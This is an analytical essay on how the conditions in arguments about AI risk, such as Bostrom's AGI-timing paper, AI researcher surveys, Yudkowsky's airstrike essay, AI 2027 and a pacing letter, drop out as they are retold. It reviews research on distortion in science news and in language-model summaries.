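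Häggström's other charge was motte-and-bailey, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's term for advancing a bold claim and retreating to a more modest one when challenged. The bold claim here would be that humanity should rush to build superintelligence, and the modest one would be that launching it can raise the life expectancy of people now alive.

The best answer is that Bostrom stated the restriction in the first version of the paper, before anyone had attacked it. Häggström admits that the dialogue in which Bostrom backs down is hypothetical. Bostrom's modest claim also isn't the kind of safe, dull statement that people usually retreat to, since many readers find it startling that a launch with a 97 per cent risk could raise life expectancy at all.

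This answer works less well against Jan Kulveit, who had made a similar charge under Bostrom's post. Kulveit expected other people to quote the paper's surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" to vaguely suggest that acceleration is desirable, then fall back on the technically correct calculation when challenged. (He swapped the terms "motte" and "bailey", calling the calculation the bailey.) Bostrom replied, "That is plausible." His honesty doesn't protect him from this charge, because such people can use his unconditional sentences just as easily whether or not he meant them as a general verdict.

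### A test for short summaries

Every short summary leaves things out, so an omission alone doesn't make one unfair. A more useful test is whether someone who has read only the summary could predict the author's answers to a few concrete questions. The tester should choose questions that matter to a decision, and choose them before looking at the summaries.

The table applies four questions to two retellings. Häggström says Bostrom is "mostly in favor of rushing ahead towards superintelligence". The line under the headline of *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), an article in the online magazine Mindplex, calls the paper a "mathematical case for cautious acceleration toward superintelligence".

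| Question | Bostrom's answer in the paper | Likely guess from Häggström's phrase | Likely guess from Mindplex's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should AGI arrive sooner than it otherwise would? | Often yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should there be a pause just before deployment? | Usually, a short one | No | Perhaps |
| If the risk is 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, should we launch today? | No, wait about nine years | Yes | Probably not |
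| Would the advice be the same if future generations counted? | He leaves this open, and cites earlier work in which very long delays can be best | Yes | Yes |

Someone who read only Häggström's phrase would probably get one answer right, and someone who read only "he wants to accelerate AI" would do no better. A reader of Mindplex's line would get two right, and might correctly guess the answer about the pause from the word "cautious". Mindplex also put the whole motto in its headline, which would help readers who realised that "berth" stands for deployment.

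Neither phrase would help readers work out whether the calculation includes future generations, although those who read Häggström's whole essay would get it right. Bostrom's own motto, "Swift to harbor, slow to berth," gives a reasonable idea of when to hurry and when to slow down, but it also doesn't indicate that the calculation counts only people now alive.

These guesses are debatable. Showing the two phrases to a few dozen people and asking them the four questions would be easy and would give a better answer than arguing over the wording.

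### False, misleading or incomplete

A summary is false if the text contradicts it. "Bostrom thinks AI is safe" is false, and so is "Bostrom is against any pause", because he favours a short pause late in development in most of his scenarios.

A summary is misleading if it leaves a typical reader believing something false, even if its author can defend every word. Häggström's "mostly" is defensible, since Bostrom recommends speed for most of AI's development. But a reader who sees "rushing ahead" will not expect a pause at the most dangerous stage, or a nine-year wait when the risk is 50 per cent.

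A summary is merely incomplete if the missing detail wouldn't change what readers think Bostrom recommends. Few readers need to know which curve he uses to represent caution about long lifespans, because it lengthens the waits only a little. Leaving out whose welfare counts is more serious, because a different choice there can reverse the recommendation.

"He wants to accelerate AI" is misleading by this standard because it leaves out the late pause and presents the result of a conditional calculation as a personal wish. But it isn't clearly false, since Bostrom does advise moving quickly to AGI and may hold something close to this view overall. Häggström saw hints of that view in an interview from October 2025. Habryka offered to bet that Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view should play a major role in humanity's decisions and sees the paper's arguments as strong reasons to accelerate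 even in many cases where the risk is very high. Häggström and Habryka may be right, but an offer to bet is weak evidence.

"If only people alive today count, Bostrom's models usually favour reaching AGI soon and pausing briefly before deployment" is a much better summary than Futurism's headline about extinction being a risk we have to take, and at 18 words it is only two words longer. Readers would learn about both the early arrival and the pause, and that the answer may change if future generations count.

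### How much should an author foresee?

Bostrom agreed that Kulveit's prediction was plausible, so he can't call later misreadings a surprise. He said in his defence that he has "no comparative advantage" in staying on message, and that trying much harder to do so would remove whatever value his work has.

That is a good reason for him not to avoid unwelcome conclusions, since philosophers would be less useful if they worked out only the implications that nobody could misuse. But it is a poor reason to leave a sentence out of an abstract. Another commenter replied that comparative advantage is an argument for trade, so someone who is bad at a task should get help with it. Bostrom thanks ten people for their comments on the paper, so he had people to ask.

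The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent about the foreseeable consequences of their errors. Her argument is mainly about mistakes in the science itself, but it extends to misunderstandings an author can foresee. How much care the author should take depends on how likely and harmful the misunderstanding is, and how hard it would be to prevent. Bostrom could have written in the abstract, "We do not count future generations, and counting them could favour much longer delays." That sentence has only 14 words, and he had already made the point in a footnote. Because the subject is human extinction, leaving it out of the abstract was a fault, though a small one compared with inventing a claim.

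People who retell the paper are responsible for their own versions. A clearer abstract would not have improved Futurism's headline, because the article itself already included the condition.

Clearer writing would not answer Häggström's complaint that Bostrom published this analysis now and put off the impersonal one. Bostrom has a better reply than Häggström allows. He published the case for future generations first, and most earlier work on the timing of AI also took the impersonal view, so the interests of people now alive had been neglected. This reply is less reassuring if the reader is a policymaker who has never heard of the 2003 paper. Häggström says the thought of policymakers getting hold of the 2026 paper gives him nightmares.

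Better caveats wouldn't remove that fear, because a developer could read the whole paper, sincerely accept that only living people count, and correctly cite the models as a reason to launch at a risk most people would refuse. Habryka shares this worry and thinks the paper argues many people "straightforwardly into the grave mistake". Here he objects to the argument itself, and answering him would take a better argument about what we owe to future generations.

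## Why do conditions drop out when a paper is retold?

Different retellings of Bostrom's paper left out different conditions. Researchers have measured similar omissions for thousands of other papers, most of them about health. Some of these omissions happen before a journalist sees the work.

### In the paper and the press release

Scientists hedge in almost every paper, but often not in the sentence that others repeat. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model found hedges in nearly all the articles from most fields. *RIGOURATE* (2026) looks at single claims instead, and reports that fewer than 5 per cent of them contain wording that states a condition. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that copying one sentence from a paper usually leaves out the conditions.

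Universities often announce a paper with a press release. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in giving advice, claiming causes, or applying animal results to people. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale, on which "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is weaker than "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

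Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the comparison with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives both sets of results as percentages, with the 2011 figure first.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release didn't |
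|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40, then 51 | 58, then 49 | 17, then 60 |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33, then 27 | 81, then 82 | 18, then 16 |
| Animal results applied to people | 36, then 21 | 86, then 72 | 10, then 9 |

News stories closely followed the press release on causes and animal results in both studies, but the link for advice appeared only in the first. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggeration explains the difference. A journalist who reports that chocolate may reduce disease might sensibly add that nobody should eat too much of it, and the coding counted that advice as exaggeration.

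Neither study proves that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since journalists might have misread the papers in the same way on their own. But scientists normally approve a release before it goes out, so Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on them. That seems fair, and there are signs that universities can do better. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that overstatement in releases fell after the 2014 study, although other things also changed in those years.

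Some of the coded exaggerations may make no difference to readers. Bratton and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did not consistently distinguish "might cause" from "linked to" or "associated with".

### Keeping the "may" and losing the condition

Writers use hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", to show how sure they are, and conditions to state when a claim applies. Journalists seem to be better at keeping hedges than conditions.

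*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) reports that news stories describe findings with less certainty than the abstracts do. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) confirms this with software that matched 1.1 million pairs of findings from 12,147 papers and 26,784 news stories. But journalists tend to overstate findings that come from a paper's limitations section, though scientists may also write more cautiously there. An author who saves the conditions for the end, as Bostrom did with his policy disclaimer, therefore puts them where they are least likely to be retold.

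Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, give an example of a retelling that was more cautious than the original paper in one way but much broader in another. The paper had found a correlation between fathers talking to adolescents about weight and the adolescents' dieting. The retelling included the hedge "could", but it made a causal claim and replaced fathers and adolescents with parents and kids in general.

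Wührl and colleagues collected 800 pairs, each matching a finding from a paper with its retelling in a news story or tweet. The papers came from medicine, psychology, biology and computer science, and people with degrees in those fields judged the pairs. The retelling was more general than the paper in 42.5 per cent of the news pairs and 67.4 per cent of the tweet pairs. It was more specific in 28.5 per cent of the news pairs and 16.5 per cent of the tweet pairs. In about a third of each group, the retelling expressed more certainty than the paper.

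These percentages are rough. The judges' average agreement was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also removed pairs with almost identical wording, which makes changes look more common than they are. The gap between tweets and news is more convincing than either figure alone, because the same problems affect both.

Large audiences tend to get less faithful versions of a finding. *Modeling Information Change* found that general news outlets changed findings more than science and technology outlets did. On Twitter, verified accounts and accounts with many followers changed them more than other accounts did, while organisations changed them less.

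### Chains of people

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes a version of the telephone game played in 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, and discussed it with the second, who then talked to the third, and so on. The researchers recorded every conversation and tracked 61 possible pieces of information.

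In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all in altered form. People along the chain added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, the loss was heaviest in the first two steps and then settled at about 20 per cent a step.

Although all the first speakers had read the same articles, one chain ended up focusing on breastfeeding and another on Greenpeace protests. Statements that triclosan was safe disappeared faster than statements that it was harmful.

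These people were talking from memory. A newsletter writer can reread the paper, so written retellings should lose less at each step, at least when the writer does reread it.

### Five conditions and three retellings

A claim can lose most of its conditions after a few retellings, even if each retelling keeps most of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim depends on five conditions, and each has a 70 per cent chance of surviving any one retelling, independently of the others. After three retellings, each condition has about a 34 per cent chance of remaining (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). On average, 1.7 of the five remain, and the chance that all five do is about 0.5 per cent.

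The 0.7 is a guess, but a reasonable one, because it falls between the survival rates in the typical triclosan chain. There, 43 per cent of the information survived the first step, and an average of about 80 per cent survived each later step. If the rate were 0.8, an average of 2.6 conditions would remain after three retellings, and all five would survive 3.5 per cent of the time.

The assumption of independence is less realistic, because someone who works from a headline loses every condition it omits at once. If the five conditions always survived or disappeared together, readers would still get 1.7 of them on average, but 34 per cent would get the whole argument and 66 per cent would get a bare slogan with no conditions. If the losses were independent, most readers would get only some of the conditions.

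Real chains are probably somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from the available counts. Wührl and colleagues found 196 pairs in which the retelling was both more general and more sensational than the paper, but both changes were so common that about 180 would be expected by chance.

A later retelling can also restore a dropped condition, which the arithmetic doesn't account for. Bostrom included the late pause again when he explained his argument on a podcast, and a reporter who reads the paper can do the same.

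### Sharing without opening

Many people who pass on an article have seen only its headline and perhaps a line or two below. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) covers more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links, shared between 2017 and 2020. Users had not clicked on about 75 per cent of the links they forwarded. Sharing without clicking was more common for politically extreme content and for content that matched the user's own politics.

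Clicks on Facebook don't show whether someone had already read the article elsewhere, so the share of unread links may be lower. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, told Penn State that people may be "bombarded with information" and not stop to think, but this was a guess that the study did not establish. The data come only from Facebook, though the researchers expect the finding to apply to other platforms, according to *Will you read past this title?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service.

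People who share a link without reading the story miss any condition in the middle of it, such as Bostrom's in the Futurism article. But unlike a paraphrase, a shared link lets anyone who doubts the headline open the full text.

### What chatbots leave out

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten language models that were in use in 2024 and early 2025. They collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals, and checked whether each summary made broader claims than the original.

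One original conclusion was that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B restated this as dulaglutide being an effective and safe treatment for such patients. It dropped the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added the word "safe".

Broad conclusions were more common in summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B than in the original medical abstracts, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models stayed closest to the originals. When the researchers compared several chatbots with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the chatbots. Those experts write for doctors, and the gap might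 have been smaller in a comparison with university press offices.

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, made broad conclusions much less likely.

The measure is strict enough to count a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim, though many readers wouldn't notice the difference. The dulaglutide example is more serious. In the older models, for which the researchers give a breakdown, the most common change was from a limited group to a whole category.

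In tests, newer models have been better at avoiding errors than omissions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers about papers on microbes and cancer. But the larger models left out more information than the smaller ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most. An answer with no distortions can still leave out a condition the reader needs.

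Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 how best to report a significant finding from a single study. Of the people, 64 per cent chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6 per cent chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the people's. The study tested choices of wording rather than summaries, but its results fit the idea that some models tend to produce confident sentences.

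In the same experiment, laypeople thought that scientific conclusions applied more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A specialist may therefore write a sweeping sentence and wrongly assume that most readers will supply the usual limits.

### Length limits

A short version of a paper may lose conditions because it has less room for them or because it has been retold several times, and often both are true. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the two effects. They had online workers shorten 16 medical abstracts of about 2,000 characters to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and 64 characters. In one group, the workers formed chains of five steps, and each saw only the previous worker's summary. In the control group, each worker shortened the original abstract directly to the target length.

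Both groups lost facts as the texts got shorter, so shortening does damage by itself. Retelling did further damage. At the same length, the chains represented the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct summaries did. One abstract said that coffee drinkers died more often, but that the link reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking, and the last summary in one chain contradicted the paper.

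A good summary early in a chain could make up for much of this. When the previous version was the best of its group, the next worker often preserved facts as well as someone working from the original, perhaps because plain language is easier to shorten than jargon. The same wasn't true of how well they preserved the conclusion. In later steps, workers also lost less when they kept the paper's key phrases instead of finding new ones.

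Length is the best-measured reason conditions drop out, but it can't explain every case, since Futurism could have kept the main condition in a headline of similar length.

### Rewards for surprise

Writers may drop a condition because the claim is more striking without it. There is good evidence that media favour striking material, at least when editors and users choose what to cover. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) followed 20.9 million papers from 2012 to 2019. News outlets covered 3.3 per cent of them and Twitter users 27.5 per cent. Both favoured novel papers, meaning those that combined earlier work in unusual ways, and news outlets favoured them more. Bad news also has an advantage, according to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*.

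This doesn't show that leaving out a condition gets a paper more attention. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether exaggerated press releases get more coverage. In the British studies, they were slightly more likely to get coverage in all six comparisons, by between 1 and 12 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to be picked up. Together, these results suggest that exaggeration may modestly increase coverage. Part of the difference could come from the research itself, if press officers exaggerate most when a paper is already newsworthy.

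### Expectations, headlines and clips

People shift a message towards what they already think. In the triclosan chains, participants who saw more risk tended to pass on more information about harms and less that was reassuring, though the correlation was only 0.25. Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated longer chains, in which a neutral message passed among worried people soon became alarming.

A reader's view of the author plausibly has the same effect. People who expected Bostrom to change sides could easily remember the sentences that fitted that expectation and forget the rest. But the experiment measured opinions about a chemical rather than an author, and none of these studies varied the paper's supposed author. Reputation does affect whether a paper gets noticed. According to Yang and colleagues, the top 50 universities produce 21 per cent of papers but get 43 per cent of the news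 coverage.

The division of labour in newsrooms is another plausible cause, because an editor who writes a headline may know the story less well than the reporter and has more reason to think about clicks. The studies of press releases can't isolate this effect. Sumner and colleagues coded the headline together with the first two sentences when they looked at causal claims. Bratton and colleagues coded only the first two sentences and still found that causal claims in 49 per cent of news stories were stronger than those in the paper, so reporters and their sources often exaggerate even where headline writers aren't involved.

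Clips cut by people with an interest in the outcome are the least studied kind of retelling. People who wanted faster AI had an obvious use for Bostrom's 2023 remark about regret. The triclosan participants skewed the message even though they had no stake in the matter, so someone with a cause to promote would presumably skew it more. None of the studies here compared clips with the full recordings, so they don't show how much more.

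### From health news to AI

Most of these figures come from medicine and psychology. The best direct check on computer science is the part of Wührl and colleagues' data that covers it. Retellings of computer science findings raised certainty in 43.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 29.1 per cent in medicine, and they also strengthened causal claims more often. They made findings more general somewhat less often, in 42.9 per cent of pairs compared with 50.2 per cent in medicine. The judges agreed even less about certainty in computer science than in the other fields, so the difference in certainty between the two fields may not be real, but there is no sign that computer science findings are not distorted.

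Unlike medical studies, arguments about existential risk seldom report an experiment, but their conditions limit their conclusions in a similar way. "In mice" limits whom a medical result applies to, and "counting only people now alive" limits whose interests are included in Bostrom's result. A reader of a medical story can guess that a trial had participants and wonder who they were. Hardly anyone who reads that extinction is a risk we have to take will wonder whether the author counted future generations, so a lost condition is probably harder to recover.

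Press releases matter less in this field. Bostrom's paper reached most people through his website, a forum, newsletters and interviews, so the closest equivalents to a press release are the abstract and the author's own posts. If the British pattern holds for them, a condition missing from them will usually be missing from later retellings.

A bigger difference between health news and arguments about AI is political. Exaggeration in health news mostly makes a result look stronger or more useful than it is. People retelling an argument about AI can drop a condition either to promote faster development or to condemn it. The rates from health news therefore give some idea of how often conditions get lost, but not of which side will benefit.

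## Have warnings about AI been cut down in the same way?

Yes, people on both sides have cut down warnings about AI. A survey of AI researchers, an essay in *TIME*, the *AI 2027* scenario, a remark about retirement savings and an open letter all became well known in versions that left out something important. But some of what the authors later complained had been left out was also missing from their own texts.

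### "Half of AI researchers"

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Its most quoted result comes from 2022, when it asked some of the researchers how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent.

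Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, helped make the figure famous in a talk called *The AI Dilemma*. According to BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers*, he told the audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark made much the same claim in *TIME*, and neither man mentioned disempowerment.

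A median is the middle answer when answers are sorted by size. If it is 10 per cent, at least half of respondents gave 10 per cent or more, so Harris had the arithmetic right. But this count shows only how many people reached a threshold. If five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 per cent, the median is 5 per cent, the mean is almost 18, and two of the five gave at least 10. The real answers have a similar spread. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that on a broader question AI Impacts asked in 2023, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2.

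The 2023 survey had four questions on the subject. These are the results from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

| What AI Impacts asked about | People who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
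| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the question about losing control got the highest median answer in both 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts assigned the first three versions of the question to respondents at random, so the wording is the most likely reason for the difference. Someone quoting the 2022 survey could have reported either 5 or 10 per cent, and 10 was the figure that spread.

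Critics mostly attacked the number of people behind the claim. AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 researchers in 2022 and 738 replied, but only 162 answered the question about control. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* counts this as a 4 per cent response rate. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* objects that the talk attributed the result to half of "over 700 top academics and researchers", and calls the claim false.

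The 4 per cent figure is a mistake. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the lead researcher, Katja Grace, explains that most questions are shown to only a random part of the sample so that the survey can include more of them. Most of the other 576 people therefore never saw this question, and the real response rate was 17 per cent. A random 162 out of 738 is enough to estimate the share among all 738 to within about seven percentage points. The 2022 survey also included the question in the last row of the table, which 559 people answered. Of these, 48 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance, which is close to Harris's "half".

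A better objection is that the people who reply may differ from those who don't. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and it puts the response rate at 15 per cent. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was negligible, the 51 per cent in the table would fall to about 8 per cent of everyone contacted. Grace gives good reasons to doubt anything that extreme. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, AI Impacts paid people to take part, and respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question, gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent before the event began.

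Grace's reply to the critics is mostly fair, and she agrees with them that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead people, because the question also covers permanent disempowerment and some respondents clearly had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Nobody knows how much of the 10 per cent refers to literal extinction.

Other retellings left out the probability. BroBible reported in its headline that half of researchers believe AI "could" cause extinction, but omitted the 10 per cent figure. Semafor wrote of the 2023 survey that nearly 58 per cent of researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". Those researchers had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, and someone who answered 5 per cent thought a better outcome 95 per cent likely. In the same survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.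 Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts frames its questions, and more careful reporting wouldn't address that complaint.

Some people with a reason to exaggerate have quoted the survey carefully. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, uses the lowest of the four shares, 38 per cent. It attributes the figure to survey respondents and adds that it is conditional on AI that can outperform humans on all tasks.

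The newest published results are still those from October 2023. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and when AlexChalk (2025) asked a forum for recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". More than a year later, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as a benchmark. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models and suspects that their answers echo published expert polls, among other things. Anyone who cites "half of AI researchers" in the present tense is therefore using opinions from before the loss-of-control incidents of 2026.

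### The airstrike sentence

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued in *TIME* that a six-month pause was far too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over time, with no exceptions for militaries. He also wanted them to track all sales of GPUs, the chips used for training, and immediately make agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

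Critics shortened this to a call for bombing data centres, or simply for violence, which leaves out who would act and when. Yudkowsky was describing a policy for governments, not private citizens. Governments would make the policy explicit in their diplomacy and would strike only if a country went ahead regardless.

Yudkowsky's defenders sometimes describe the strike as ordinary treaty enforcement, which makes it sound milder than what he proposed. Enforcing a treaty normally means holding a country to a promise it has made. His sentence is about a country that has made no such promise, so readers who are shocked at the idea of bombing a state for declining to sign have understood him correctly.

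Vice reported in a headline that Yudkowsky considers nuclear war "preferable" to developing advanced AI, though the article quoted the airstrike passage at length. He had written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should accept "some risk" of one to reduce the risk of large training runs. The headline replaced the risk of nuclear war with nuclear war itself, and extinction with the development of AI. Yudkowsky might not mind the second change much, because he thinks building advanced AI would lead to extinction. But to a reader who doubts this, the headline makes him sound willing to accept nuclear war just to stop a new technology.

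Yudkowsky replied on Twitter, correctly, that he had never proposed using nuclear weapons first. He said that if he had meant that, he would have written it very clearly, and that people should put less trust in anyone who told them otherwise. He had been worried that a country such as Russia might threaten a nuclear response to any conventional attack and assume that the allies would back down, when they felt they had to strike. This is a sensible point about deterrence, but it also confirms that his policy carries a risk of nuclear war, which is what upset many of his critics. His reply answers the people who accused him of wanting a nuclear first strike but not those who said he was willing to bomb data centres.

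### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, tells a detailed story about the next few years. AI companies automate their own research in 2027, and superintelligence soon follows. In one of the story's two endings, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the developers slow down and people stay in control.

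*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists the scenario in a table of experts' predictions for AGI, with the date "2027". This presents a story about one way events could go as a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Popular versions often went further and treated 2027 as the year AI would destroy humanity, although this happens later even in the bad ending.

A scenario has to put its events in some year, and the authors chose one they considered the most likely. The most likely year can still be improbable. If someone gives 2027 a 12 per cent chance and every other year less, 2027 is their best single guess but will probably be wrong. The authors were very uncertain about the timing. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would take until after 2195. Lifland's range ran from 2028 to 2165.

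By then Kokotajlo had said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The *Guardian* reported this as an expert delaying his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. It was useful to keep the word "possible", but Kokotajlo had changed his forecast of what AI would be able to do. He hadn't set a date for humanity's destruction, and a change of two or three years is tiny compared with a range of 168 years.

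The authors replied that news coverage of AI 2027 contained serious errors, and that their median estimates were already later than 2027 when they published. That is correct, and a reporter could have checked it. But reporters are only partly to blame, because the title contains a year, and few people who repeat a title know the difference between a most likely year and a median. A title without a date would have left the authors with less to explain, though it would probably have attracted fewer readers.

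Reading *AI 2027* as a prophecy also hides that its authors wrote it because they think people can still change what happens. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the same group, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by serious efforts to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If those talks failed, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. People who believed doom had a fixed date would have no reason to work out such plans.

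### "So sure we're all going to die"

In October 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said on a podcast that he hadn't paid into his 401(k) retirement account for a decade. The host, Nicholas Thompson, asked whether he thought there was more than a 50 per cent chance that humans won't be around in ten years. Soares answered that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point".

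*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported this in Fortune and described the odds as "better than even". Futurism published its version a day later, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026). The headline continues "Because He's So Sure We're All Going to Die", and the description shown in search results refers to "the certainty of an AI apocalypse".

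A better-than-even chance of extinction could mean 51 per cent, which leaves a nearly even chance of survival. Wilkins acknowledges this uncertainty in his first sentence, where he writes that AI is "more likely than not" to wipe out humanity within a decade. He also quotes Soares saying "I don't think it's inevitable". But the headline, which is the part most people see, omits the uncertainty, just as Futurism's headline about Bostrom left out his condition.

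"So sure" has some basis, however. Soares compared his position to a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, in which he would be sure of losing without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate. The two statements are consistent if he is sure what happens once someone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, but much less sure that someone will do so within ten years. With invented numbers, a 95 per cent chance of extinction if it is built and a 60 per cent chance that it is built by 2036 give 57 per cent overall. Futurism's headline conveys his confidence about the outcome but omits the condition that someone builds a superintelligence.

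The word "because", which is also in Fortune's headline, is doubtful too. Soares stopped contributing around 2016, so the reason can't be his estimate of "more than 50%", which is his view "at this point", in 2026. He may well have had similar worries in 2016, though, since he had joined MIRI in 2014. In Fortune's headline, the reason is that he is an "AI kills all humans guy", but in the interview he used that phrase to explain that he worries more about extinction than about jobs.

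TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) covered the same material more accurately. Its headline says that AI "could" wipe out humanity within a decade, and the story includes Soares's view that people "could absolutely still stop this race". The article is about as striking as Futurism's version, so Wilkins could have been accurate without losing many readers.

Soares comes closest to replying when he says that extinction isn't inevitable. That is a fair answer to the charge of "certainty", but a weaker one to people who find him overconfident, since MIRI puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments fail to act.

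### The letter about pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

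The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their number grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 in the version that Willison (2026) describes.

Some coverage turned a request for a way to slow AI into a request to slow it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* preserves the difference with just two words, "a way". Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* loses it in the headline but restores it just below with "if necessary". MediaPost's *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) describes a letter "urging the U.S. government to slow the pace of AI development", even though this comes from a full sentence of summary, which had more room than a headline. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety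 slowdown* (2026) combines two proposals in the phrase "an AI pause or pacing mechanism".

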